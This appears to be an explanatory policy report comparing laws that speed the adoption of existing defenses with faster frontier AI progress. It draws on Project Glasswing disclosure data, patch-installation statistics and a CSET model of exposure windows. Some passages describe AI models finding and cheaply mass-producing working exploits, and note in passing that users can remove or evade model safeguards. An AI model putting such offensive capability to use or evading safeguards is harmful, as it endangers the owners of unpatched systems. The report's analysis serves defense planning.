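# Policies that speed the adoption of defenses, compared with faster AI progress

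## What are adoption policies, and why set them against faster AI?

An adoption policy is a law, order, subsidy or approval meant to get an existing defense used sooner or more widely. Examples include a deadline for government agencies to fix a known software flaw, a grant to help a rural hospital pay for security staff, and a regulator's approval of a vaccine for a virus that has not yet caused an outbreak. These policies aim to shorten the time between when a defense becomes available and when it protects people, not to create new defenses.

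Governments that face cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and misbehaving AI systems can also speed up progress in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, expecting those models to yield better defenses than the present ones. How this option compares with adoption policies depends largely on which steps take the most time between discovering a danger and being protected against it.

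### From a weakness to protection

Protection against a new danger takes four steps. Someone finds the weakness, someone makes a remedy, someone approves or releases it, and the people at risk install or take it.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the program that lets engineers at a water utility log in from home. A flaw that an attacker can use to break in or cause harm is called a vulnerability. The researcher tells the software's maker, which writes a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw), tests it and releases it. The utility must then learn that the patch exists, check that the new version does not disrupt its pumps, find an hour when the system can go down, and install it. Until then the patch does not protect the utility. Its release may even increase the risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new, see what the maker repaired, and write an exploit,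 which is working code that uses the flaw. A system's exposure window is the period when an exploit exists and the system is still unprotected.

AI has shortened the first step most visibly. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, describes how Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic revealed in spring 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in long-standing, essential software. Models can also help write patches, though CSIS says the strongest results in AI-assisted monitoring and repair still come from controlled or pilot settings. At the last step, AI can rank patches by urgency and help test them, but the owner must decide whether the utility will accept an hour's outage or hire someone to do the work, and those decisions depend on the owner's budget.

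Shortening the first half of the chain can therefore lengthen the exposure window. As an invented example, suppose an exploit appears ten days after a patch is released and the utility installs the patch after thirty days. The window is twenty days. If AI lets attackers write the exploit in one day and the utility keeps its old pace, the window grows to twenty-nine days. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time defenders have between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

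Vaccines are delayed at different stages. AI can speed up the early work, in which laboratories identify the pathogen and sequence its genome and developers design a candidate. Trials in people then take as long as it takes to recruit volunteers, wait for their immune systems to respond and watch for side effects. A regulator reviews the results. Factories have to make every dose, whereas a software maker can copy a patch at almost no cost, and health services have to deliver the doses to people who are willing to take them. Better models may help to plan a trial or run a factory, but regulators, budgets and public trust determine much of the pace from the trials onward.

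### Five kinds of lever

Adoption policies differ in how they move the people who hold up the chain.

| Lever | How it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Orders a party to act by a set date | Patch deadlines for US federal civilian agencies |
| Conditions of sale | Keeps a product off the market unless its maker meets security duties | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
| Cost-shifting | Makes a party that could have prevented a harm pay for it | Liability of software makers for insecure products |
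| Help | Makes it cheaper or easier for defenders to act | Warnings, grants, shared security services |
| Preparation | Settles approval and supply before an emergency | Vaccines cleared and stocked before an outbreak |

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues many of the orders to adopt defenses and provides much of the help. Established by a 2018 act, it describes itself in its strategic plan as the country's cyber defense agency and the national coordinator for the security and resilience of critical infrastructure, such as power and water (CISA, 2025). Its orders, called binding operational directives, are compulsory for federal civilian agencies. BOD 26-04, dated 10 June 2026, requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws rapidly and lets them defer the rest. Agencies must judge the risk by whether the machine faces the public internet,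 whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether the attack can be automated, and how much damage a successful break-in would allow.

CISA can give binding orders only to federal agencies. The directive does not cover federal contractors, as the law firm Wiley explained in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), although agencies must review their contracts with firms that run systems for them. CISA offers city water systems warnings and advice. Senator Elissa Slotkin gave an example at a hearing on 19 November 2026, reported in MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. She said that in July the agency had identified a threat to water systems and sent staff to brief those concerned.

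This kind of help takes staff, and a government can cut them even while it invests in better tools. Roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The White House said in late November 2026 that the agency had since added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more in the coming months. McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA had scaled back its assistance to infrastructure operators even as the administration promoted AI-driven defense tools.

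No single policy is best in every case. Economists usually contrast rules set in advance with liability after the event, and Moore's *The Economics of Cybersecurity* applied this contrast to cybersecurity in 2010. Rules can prevent the first accident, but the regulator has to know what the minimum standard should be. Liability leaves that judgment to firms, but it fails where courts do not hold them responsible or where they cannot pay. The usual advice is to place liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, according to teaching slides from CyBOK, a reference project on cybersecurity knowledge.

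Moore thought that rules and liability both worked poorly in cybersecurity, and he gave more weight to disclosure. By then 44 US states required organizations to tell people when their personal data had leaked, and researchers who compared states before and after such laws found a small but statistically significant fall in fraud. Disclosure belongs in two rows of the table. It shifts costs, since a firm that must publish its failure loses reputation, and it helps other defenders learn which attacks are under way.

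### Why defenders under-use what they have

These policies would be unnecessary if owners installed every worthwhile patch unprompted. The main reason to expect that they won't is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Suppose that installing a patch costs a company $10,000 in staff time and lost business. If the company skips it, its own expected loss is $6,000, and its customers and neighboring networks can expect to lose another $20,000. Skipping the patch saves the company $4,000 but leaves everyone combined $16,000 worse off.

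Moore's examples follow this pattern. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely. One botnet, Reactor Mailer, used at least 220,000 infected machines a day and at its peak sent more than 180 billion spam messages daily, 60 percent of the world total. The machines' owners had little reason to clean them, because the spam went to other people. Electricity companies saved money by connecting their control systems to ordinary internet technology, while most of the loss from a long blackout would fall on the public.

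Defenses that depend on other people's choices do worse still. Moore compares two pairs of secure internet protocols. DNSSEC and S-BGP, which protect the internet's address book and its routing, improve security only once many other networks have upgraded too, and few had adopted them by 2010. All four protocols were technically available, but SSH and IPSec spread much more successfully because they immediately protect the connections of whoever installs them. Vaccination is similar, since a person who stays unvaccinated may infect others. Makers of a vaccine for a future outbreak also face the problem that hardly anyone wants to buy it before the outbreak.

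Buyers also cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software, so they refuse to pay extra for security, and makers have less reason to supply it. According to Moore, this lack of information more likely leads society to spend on the wrong defenses than to spend too little on security overall.

*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argues that an externality alone does not prove a market failure, that the alleged failures are at a minimum much smaller than they look, and that naive regulation could do more harm than good. The invented company above shows how the first point can be true. If its own expected loss were $12,000 instead of $6,000, it would install the patch out of self-interest, and the $20,000 at stake for others would not affect the decision. The externality argument therefore predicts which way owners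 will err, but not how often or by how much. Nor does it imply that owners should patch everything at once. Moore himself insists that some insecurity is worth accepting where the cure costs more than the harm.

### Two ideas behind the comparison

Differential technological development is the strategy of favoring protective technologies over dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned it into advice for research funders and regulators, using low-emission energy as their example of a technology that societies sped up to limit a harm. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, describes three kinds of protective technology in a separate chapter (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*). Safety technologies modify the risky technology,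 as carbon capture does for a power plant. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the damage without changing the risky technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger.

The strategy does not clearly favor faster frontier AI. Sandberg argues that it works best for technologies that act directly on the problem, and badly for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often both good and bad. Frontier AI is general-purpose, and a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The strategy therefore supports specific protective tools, such as new encryption that can withstand quantum computers, more firmly than it supports general AI progress.

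Invention is also only part of the task. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use. According to Sandberg, military resentment delayed the locks for many years despite a mandate, and the armed forces may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. The technology had arrived early enough, but the people responsible for it did not want it. In *Differential technology development*, a forum post that introduced their paper, Sandbrink and his co-authors saw merit in widening the idea beyond devices to include methods and the design of institutions. Under that wider definition, adoption policy is a form of differential development.

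The second idea, societal adaptation, is closer to the subject. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. The paper traces a path from an AI system's development, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and then to wider impact. Measures that act on development or diffusion change which capabilities exist or who can access them, and the paper calls these capability-modifying. Adaptation covers measures that act on the later stages, from use onward.

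The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear phishing messages, which are emails tailored to trick particular employees. A company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that fewer attacks take place (avoidance). It can train employees to spot the messages and limit who may open sensitive files, so that fewer attacks succeed (defense). It can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy). Patch deadlines also count as defense, as do requirements that a human approve high-stakes decisions, one of the paper's suggestions for keeping control of AI systems. Some forms of adaptation are not adoption policies. For example, a new criminal penalty for election interference may deter misuse without putting any defensive product into use.

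Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on control of the models alone. First, training becomes cheaper, so more actors can build a given capability. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later one company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, users can remove or evade safeguards. Third, restrictions block good uses as well as bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues accept that adaptation may be slow, because it needs shared understanding, capable institutions and often international coordination. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

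### What the two camps disagree about

People who favor faster AI argue that delay makes the world less safe. In the Trump administration's version of this argument, as CSIS summarizes it, detailed regulation would slow American innovation, and the country must keep or raise its pace to outcompete China. CSIS adds that this view is unsubstantiated and that not even all large technology companies share it. Sandberg reports a more general argument that a safe and very capable AI might detect and solve problems in biotechnology and other fields, so the world remains exposed to its current risks until it has one.

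Suppose some catastrophe currently has a probability *p* of happening each year, and faster AI would end that danger *d* years sooner. Faster AI would then avoid a risk of roughly *p* × *d*. If *p* is 0.2 percent and *d* is five years, that is about one percentage point, so speeding up AI is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the danger from AI itself. Both numbers are open to dispute, and so is the assumption that the danger ends once AI designs a remedy. If hospitals or utilities take four of those five years to begin using the remedy, designing it early avoids much less risk.

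The opposing camp points to that delay. Attackers still break in through flaws for which patches exist, and CISA says that flaws already known to be exploited are a frequent way in. The camp's argument is that getting existing patches installed should therefore be cheaper than speeding up AI, and that it gives attackers no new capability. Supporters of faster AI can answer that manual repair will not keep up once attackers have strong models. CSIS accepts much of that answer and wants AI built deeply into cyber defenses. But it also expects severe vulnerability before those defenses are fully in place, and it asks Congress to fund open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities.

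Few people support only one of the two approaches. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend defensive AI, and point out that frontier models may for a time be more capable than the models available to everyone. Staged access uses that lead by giving selected defenders a capable model before its general release, as leading American developers did with their strongest cyber models in spring 2026. The two approaches conflict more when one delays the other. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Supporters of faster AI see the review as 30 days without a better tool, while supporters of adoption policies see it as time to repair systems, which helps only if the systems' owners use it.

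## Where do fixes get stuck today?

Project Glasswing provides one of the most detailed public records of what happens to software flaws after an AI model finds them. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organizations that build or maintain essential software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners reported finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic concluded that finding flaws had become so much easier that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch them.

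### What happened to the open-source findings

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The maintainers of these projects are often volunteers. By 22 May the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, including some that no reviewer had checked, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

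Each of these steps takes human labor. A reviewer reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainer must then understand the report and design a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a flaw of high or critical severity. At that rate, a maintainer who received ten such reports and handled them one at a time would finish the last patch after about twenty weeks. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports to give them time to design patches.

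Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Even at its relatively slow pace, the company was adding reports to an already overloaded system.

Newer figures help test these explanations. The table compares totals for flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and include findings by Anthropic's other models.

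| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the number of reports rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At least 28,000 candidates had yet to reach the maintainers, because they had neither completed an outside firm's review nor gone directly to a project.

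The 90-day window explains fewer of the missing patches now than it did in May. It had closed by the end of August for every flaw reported by 22 May. The 629 patches known in November would cover only about two-fifths of those 1,596 reports, even if every patch was for one of them. But not every missing patch means an unfixed flaw, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the early reports without a human check, and some of those were presumably false alarms or duplicates.

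In October Anthropic tried another way around the shortage of reviewers. Its free OSS Scanner sends findings to maintainers who sign up, without a human reviewing them first (Help Net Security, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). This speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers to check the findings. Anthropic says the service is for teams that already keep up with their verified serious reports, which excludes the projects with the worst backlogs.

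How much work the service adds depends on the quality of its reports. Penetration testers, who break into systems with permission to test them, assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

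The results were different for curl, a file-transfer program. Stenberg (2026), the project's lead, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November, of which Anthropic itself rated 44 low and one medium. By 14 November, the curl team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the others to be ordinary bugs, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. The two results are compatible because the testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, where mistaking an ordinary bug for a vulnerability is probably less common.

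Curl was already under strain before that email arrived. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg described getting about ten new reports a day from all sources and spending most of a week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. His team decided to handle reports of low and medium severity in public and keep only the serious ones private. This lets more people help, but it also shows attackers minor flaws before a fix exists.

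### The dispute over the numbers

Critics doubt both the size of Anthropic's totals and how it reports them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the company's claims with its ledger, a public list of each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information on vulnerabilities. In September he counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger and 202 were marked "fixed" there. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched.

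The gap has widened since. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that Garrity counted 217 fixed entries in the ledger on 9 November, against 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic's publication rules may account for part of the difference. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), the company generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so that users have time to install it. But that period had passed by November for the 421 flaws that Anthropic counted as patched by early September, and the ledger listed only about half that number as fixed. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the article appeared.

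Garrity also questions the claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real, since the November ledger contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Much of this disagreement comes from how the rate is defined. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as real if outside firms confirm it, even if somebody had already reported the bug or the maintainer will not fix it. A finding can therefore count as a success for the model but give the maintainer nothing useful to do. Patches are the better measure of how much defense the program has produced, and Anthropic itself calls them more reliable.

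Severity is the other point in dispute. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both the model and a maintainer, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The firms that Anthropic engages agree with the model far more often, giving the same rating for 88 percent of 1,868 findings on the dashboard. But that figure covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic puts severe flaws first when it chooses what to report. In the less selective May sample, reviewers upheld a high or critical rating for 62 percent of the findings they checked. Anthropic explains that maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model does not have. For example, a memory error may look critical in isolation but matter little if no outsider can reach that part of the program.

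The security writer Bruce Schneier was even more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of them, and he objected that the company was asking for trust while withholding the details. As part of its reply, Anthropic publishes for each ledger entry a hash, a short code computed from the full report. Once the report is public, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed since Anthropic published the hash. This shows that the finding existed by then, but outsiders cannot judge whether it mattered until the report is released.

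The critics and Anthropic disagree much less about where fixes get stuck. Garrity, one of the critics, calls AI tools incredibly valuable for finding flaws. His figures show fewer completed fixes than Anthropic's do, which makes the shortage of checking and repair look worse.

### Where fixing is fast

Repairs go much faster when the organization that finds a flaw also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* lists 180 of them as severe, 80 as moderate and 11 as minor. Mozilla can assign its own engineers to fix such flaws, and it needs nobody else's agreement to change the browser.

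Anthropic reports a similar result for Claude Security, a tool companies use to scan and repair their own software. In the three weeks after its launch, customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities, many times the number of open-source patches Anthropic could count by then. This was even though the tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model that Anthropic considers less capable than Mythos Preview at finding sophisticated flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how severe the customers' vulnerabilities were.

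Large vendors are also fixing more vulnerabilities. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft's November release fixed nearly 1,100, bringing its total for the year above 5,100. In 2025, Microsoft averaged around 100 a month.

Open-source projects can also fix flaws quickly. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm privately reported eight flaws to the maintainers of aiohttp, a library for building web programs, who wrote and merged all the fixes within hours. Eight reports that the firm had already checked are a manageable load, unlike ten a day of mixed quality. A short queue of reports that maintainers can trust therefore helps, as ownership does.

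### From a released patch to a protected machine

A patch often has to pass through another organization before users can install it. In mid-October 2026, Linux developers fixed a serious flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most people get Linux from a distributor, which packages the code and sends out updates. On 31 October, two of the largest distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The fix was public and four lines long. One researcher found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the networking feature that an attack could use, and saw traffic that appeared to be searching for them.

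Once the update arrives, the owner has to install it. The broadest measurements of this step come from the yearly data breach report by Verizon, the US telecommunications company. The 2026 edition tracks flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Owners have the most reason to patch these flaws, yet more than 13,000 organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, CyberScoop reported. The median time to fully repair a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

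Verizon used data from companies whose software scans customers' machines for flaws, including Qualys and Tenable. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes Qualys's contribution, an analysis of more than a billion anonymized repair records over four yearly reports. Analysts counted the share of instances, each one flaw on one machine, that were still open each week after CISA added the flaw to the catalog. In 2025, 35 percent were still open after 28 days, compared with 27 percent in 2024, and about 9 percent showed no sign of being repaired.

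Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from detection to repair, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because the two figures measure different things. Suppose a company has 100 laptops with the same flaw. It patches half of them by day 9, but the last one belongs to an employee on leave and isn't patched until day 43. The median repair time per laptop is then 9 days, but the company takes 43 days to remove the flaw completely. The slower figure is a better measure of exposure, since attackers may need just one unpatched machine. Even that figure is probably too low, because the organizations never finished repairing most of the flaws, and a median of completion times can hardly include flaws without a completion date.

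The decline came even though organizations closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, according to Abbasi. The number linked to the KEV catalog had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median organization had about 50 percent more KEV flaws to repair than a year earlier, SecurityWeek (2026) reported. AI probably did not cause the slowdown, because Verizon's data run from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), which was before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organizations were already falling behind when the larger releases of 2026 began.

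### How much time attackers leave

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of those releases on 1 May 2026. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their technology, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He expected AI to quickly expose the weak code that suppliers had built up over decades by putting short-term gains ahead of resilience. Microsoft's figures for the autumn fit that forecast.

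Defenders may have only days to patch a flaw after it is disclosed. In early November, researchers described a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, that let anyone who typed a long enough password into certain Linux systems. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on 9 November and gave federal agencies three days to patch. By 13 November, several security firms had seen attacks, according to Hackaday, including one in which a group installed a hidden backdoor apparently written with AI.

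Exploits have also become cheap to produce in bulk. In October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel for ten days. It produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 each, according to Hackaday, whereas the hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for an exploit of this type. The exploits give full control of a machine only to someone who already has some access to it, so an attacker would need another flaw to get in.

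Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is also becoming less safe. The OpenSSH developers say that other researchers independently found several bugs that had already been found with AI tools, and they now plan more frequent releases instead of saving fixes up. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that other people had found and patched before Anthropic reported them.

So far, the number of exploited vulnerabilities has not risen with the number discovered. VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 found no yearly growth in exploited vulnerabilities, although total disclosures had risen sharply, as Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities that received a public catalog number in 2026 up to mid-November, only around 200 had entered the KEV catalog. These counts are minimums, because some attacks go unnoticed and others come later.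 Even so, an owner who cannot install every patch can remove much of the danger by quickly installing the right few hundred. Verizon's 26 percent figure is troubling because it concerns the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog.

### Why administrators delay

Most delays come from routine steps. Administrators must test an update and find time for an outage, and in many organizations they must also wait for a fixed maintenance window and a manager's approval. Abbasi names the combination of human sorting, maintenance windows and approvals as the likely limit on repair speed. If a company permits changes only once a month, even an urgent patch can wait almost four weeks.

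Downtime matters most where computers control physical equipment. The NCSC recommends that organizations install updates by default, except on safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. A faulty update to a hospital monitor or a water pump could injure people sooner than an attacker would. For other systems, the agency suggests automatic updates that need no restart, where the supplier offers them, which avoid the outage and save much of the staff time.

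A larger number of patches strains staff time more directly than any other limit. Verizon's researchers wrote that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time" to patch them all. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the backlog as demand that has outgrown capacity. According to Abbasi, organizations that do better than average predict which flaws attackers will use and start fixing them days or weeks before CISA lists them. In 2025, these and other organizations repaired 63.7 million instances before the listing, 30 percent more than in 2024, but the total workload grew by 78 percent.

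Abbasi concludes that adding staff or tools could not close such a gap, and that companies need automated repair. Qualys sells automated repair products. Its data show that repair capacity has grown more slowly than the workload, but they don't show that capacity cannot grow faster.

Installing patches faster doesn't help equipment whose maker has stopped issuing them. The NCSC tells owners to bring such equipment back under support or replace it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. Replacement costs far more than an update and can take a whole budget cycle. Until then, owners can take the equipment off the public internet or isolate it from the rest of the network so a break-in does less damage.

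## How much does faster patch installation help compared with faster discovery?

The share of machines that attackers can break into depends on how fast vendors write patches, how fast owners install them and how fast attackers write exploits. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), modeled these speeds to estimate which improvement would protect the most machines. It concluded that faster installation would help far more than faster patch writing, and that better tools for discovering vulnerabilities might do more harm than good.

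Their data on the race come from studies published between 2015 and 2018, before AI models could exploit serious flaws on their own. The results therefore describe the race as it was then, but anyone can put newer speeds into the same equations.

### How the model works

The clock starts on the day a vulnerability becomes public. By then 78 percent of vulnerabilities already have a patch, and the model covers the other 22 percent. The technical companion paper, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), gives each delay as a curve, with *t* in days. For patch writing the curve is

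Patch written by day *t* = 1 − e^(−(*t*/18.2)^0.57)

The exponent of 0.57 makes the curve steep at first and then very flat, because vendors tend to write a patch soon or leave the flaw for a long time. Half of the missing patches exist after about 10 days, but 7 percent are still missing after 100. Installation is slower:

Patch installed within *t* days of its release = 1 − e^(−*t*/144)

Under this exponential curve, every unpatched machine has the same chance of receiving the patch each day, and half of the machines have it after 100 days.

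Owners cannot install a patch that does not exist, so the model adds the two delays together. If the vendor finishes on day *s*, owners have *t* − *s* days left to install the patch. The model weights each possible *s* by *w*(*s*), the probability density that the vendor finishes then:

*P*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *w*(*s*) × (1 − e^(−(*t*−*s*)/144)) d*s*

*P*(*t*) is the share of machines with the patch by day *t*. (The paper prints the symbols for cumulative probabilities in this integral, but the calculation works only with densities.) The attackers' curve comes from ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits:

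*X*(*t*) = 0.135 × *t*^0.349 × e^(−0.00079*t*)

*X*(*t*) is the share of vulnerabilities that have an exploit. It reaches one half after about 50 days and never exceeds about 80 percent, because attackers never write exploits for some flaws. A machine is exposed when an exploit exists and the patch is not yet installed:

Exposure(*t*) = *X*(*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))

Exposure peaks at 41 percent on day 55 and falls to 8.5 percent after a year. Multiplying the two terms assumes that attackers do not write exploits sooner for flaws that owners patch slowly. If attackers do, the real exposure is higher.

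### What each improvement would gain

According to Lohn and Jackson, making installation five times faster would lower the peak by about 25 percent, while eliminating the patch-writing delay would lower it by about 13 percent. Putting the paper's published parameters into its equations gives a somewhat larger gain from faster installation, with the peak falling from 41 to about 28 percent of machines. The differences are greater at day 100. The figures below come from the same calculation.

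| Change | Exposure at day 100 | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 37.5% | |
| No patch-writing delay | 31% | 17% lower |
| Installation five times faster | 9.6% | 74% lower |
| Both of these | 1.9% | 95% lower |
| Instant exploits | 60% | 60% higher |
| Instant exploits, no patch-writing delay | 50% | 33% higher |
| Instant exploits, installation five times faster | 15% | 59% lower |

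The CSET report rounds some of these results, giving a cut of about 20 percent for removing the writing delay and a rise of 30 percent for instant exploits with instant patches. It also states that fivefold faster installation would decrease day-100 exposure by "400 percent", and CSET's one-page summary, *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, repeats the figure. Exposure cannot fall by more than 100 percent, and the correct decrease is 74 percent. Lohn and Jackson probably meant that baseline exposure is about four times the new figure, since 37.5 divided by 9.6 is 3.9. The report adds that removing the writing delay would achieve "twenty times less", apparently by dividing 400 by 20. The reduction from faster installation is actually about four times as large, at 74 percent compared with 17 percent.

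If AI makes writing both exploits and patches instantaneous, the attackers gain more, because only the patch must still wait for installation.

Faster patch writing becomes much more valuable once installation is fast. On its own, it lowers exposure from 37.5 to 31 percent. After a fivefold speedup in installation, it lowers exposure from 9.6 to 1.9 percent, because nearly half of the machines still unpatched are waiting for a vendor to write the patch. This applies only to the 22 percent of vulnerabilities that become public without a patch, since the others already have one at disclosure.

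### Why neglected machines reduce the gain

A simplified example makes the effect of installation speed easier to check. Assume that the patch is ready on day 0, that half of the exploits exist after 50 days, and that half of the machines have the patch after 100 days:

Exposure(*t*) = (1 − 2^(−*t*/50)) × 2^(−*t*/100)

On day 100, three-quarters of the exploits exist and half the machines lack the patch, so exposure is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 percent. This matches the full model's figure by coincidence. If the installation half-life falls from 100 days to 20, five halvings leave 3.1 percent of machines unpatched, and exposure is about 2.3 percent. With instant exploits, exposure is 50 percent at the 100-day half-life and 3.1 percent at the 20-day half-life.

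This sixteenfold improvement is too much to expect in practice, because the formula assumes that every owner speeds up equally, even those who neglect their machines. Suppose instead that 10 percent of machines never receive the patch and the rest speed up. Exposure on day 100 then falls from 41 to 9.6 percent, a fourfold improvement. Exposure after a year falls only from 17 to 10 percent, and nearly all of what remains is on the machines that never receive the patch. The assumed 10 percent is close to Qualys's figure of about 9 percent for instances with no sign of repair.

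Long delays are also common among software makers. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long repair times were far more common than an exponential curve fitted to the data predicted. The data cover the time until a project fixes its code, not until owners install the fix, so they support the general point about long delays but do not measure how many machines stay unpatched.

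A policy that mainly helps owners who already install patches quickly to do so even faster will therefore achieve less than the CSET model predicts. The remaining exposure depends on whether the policy reaches owners who would otherwise not install patches at all.

### Does faster searching use up the flaws?

Lohn and Jackson model discovery separately. A searcher finds many flaws at first and fewer as the easy ones run out:

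*R*(*t*) = *C* × *t*^(−*α*)

*R* is the number of flaws found per week, *C* sets the initial rate and *α* determines how quickly the rate falls. Adding up the finds between weeks *T*₁ and *T*₂ gives the total:

*S* = *C*/(1 − *α*) × (*T*₂^(1−*α*) − *T*₁^(1−*α*))

The total approaches a limit if *α* is above 1, because the term with *T*₂ shrinks toward zero as the search continues. If *α* is below 1, that term and the total grow without limit.

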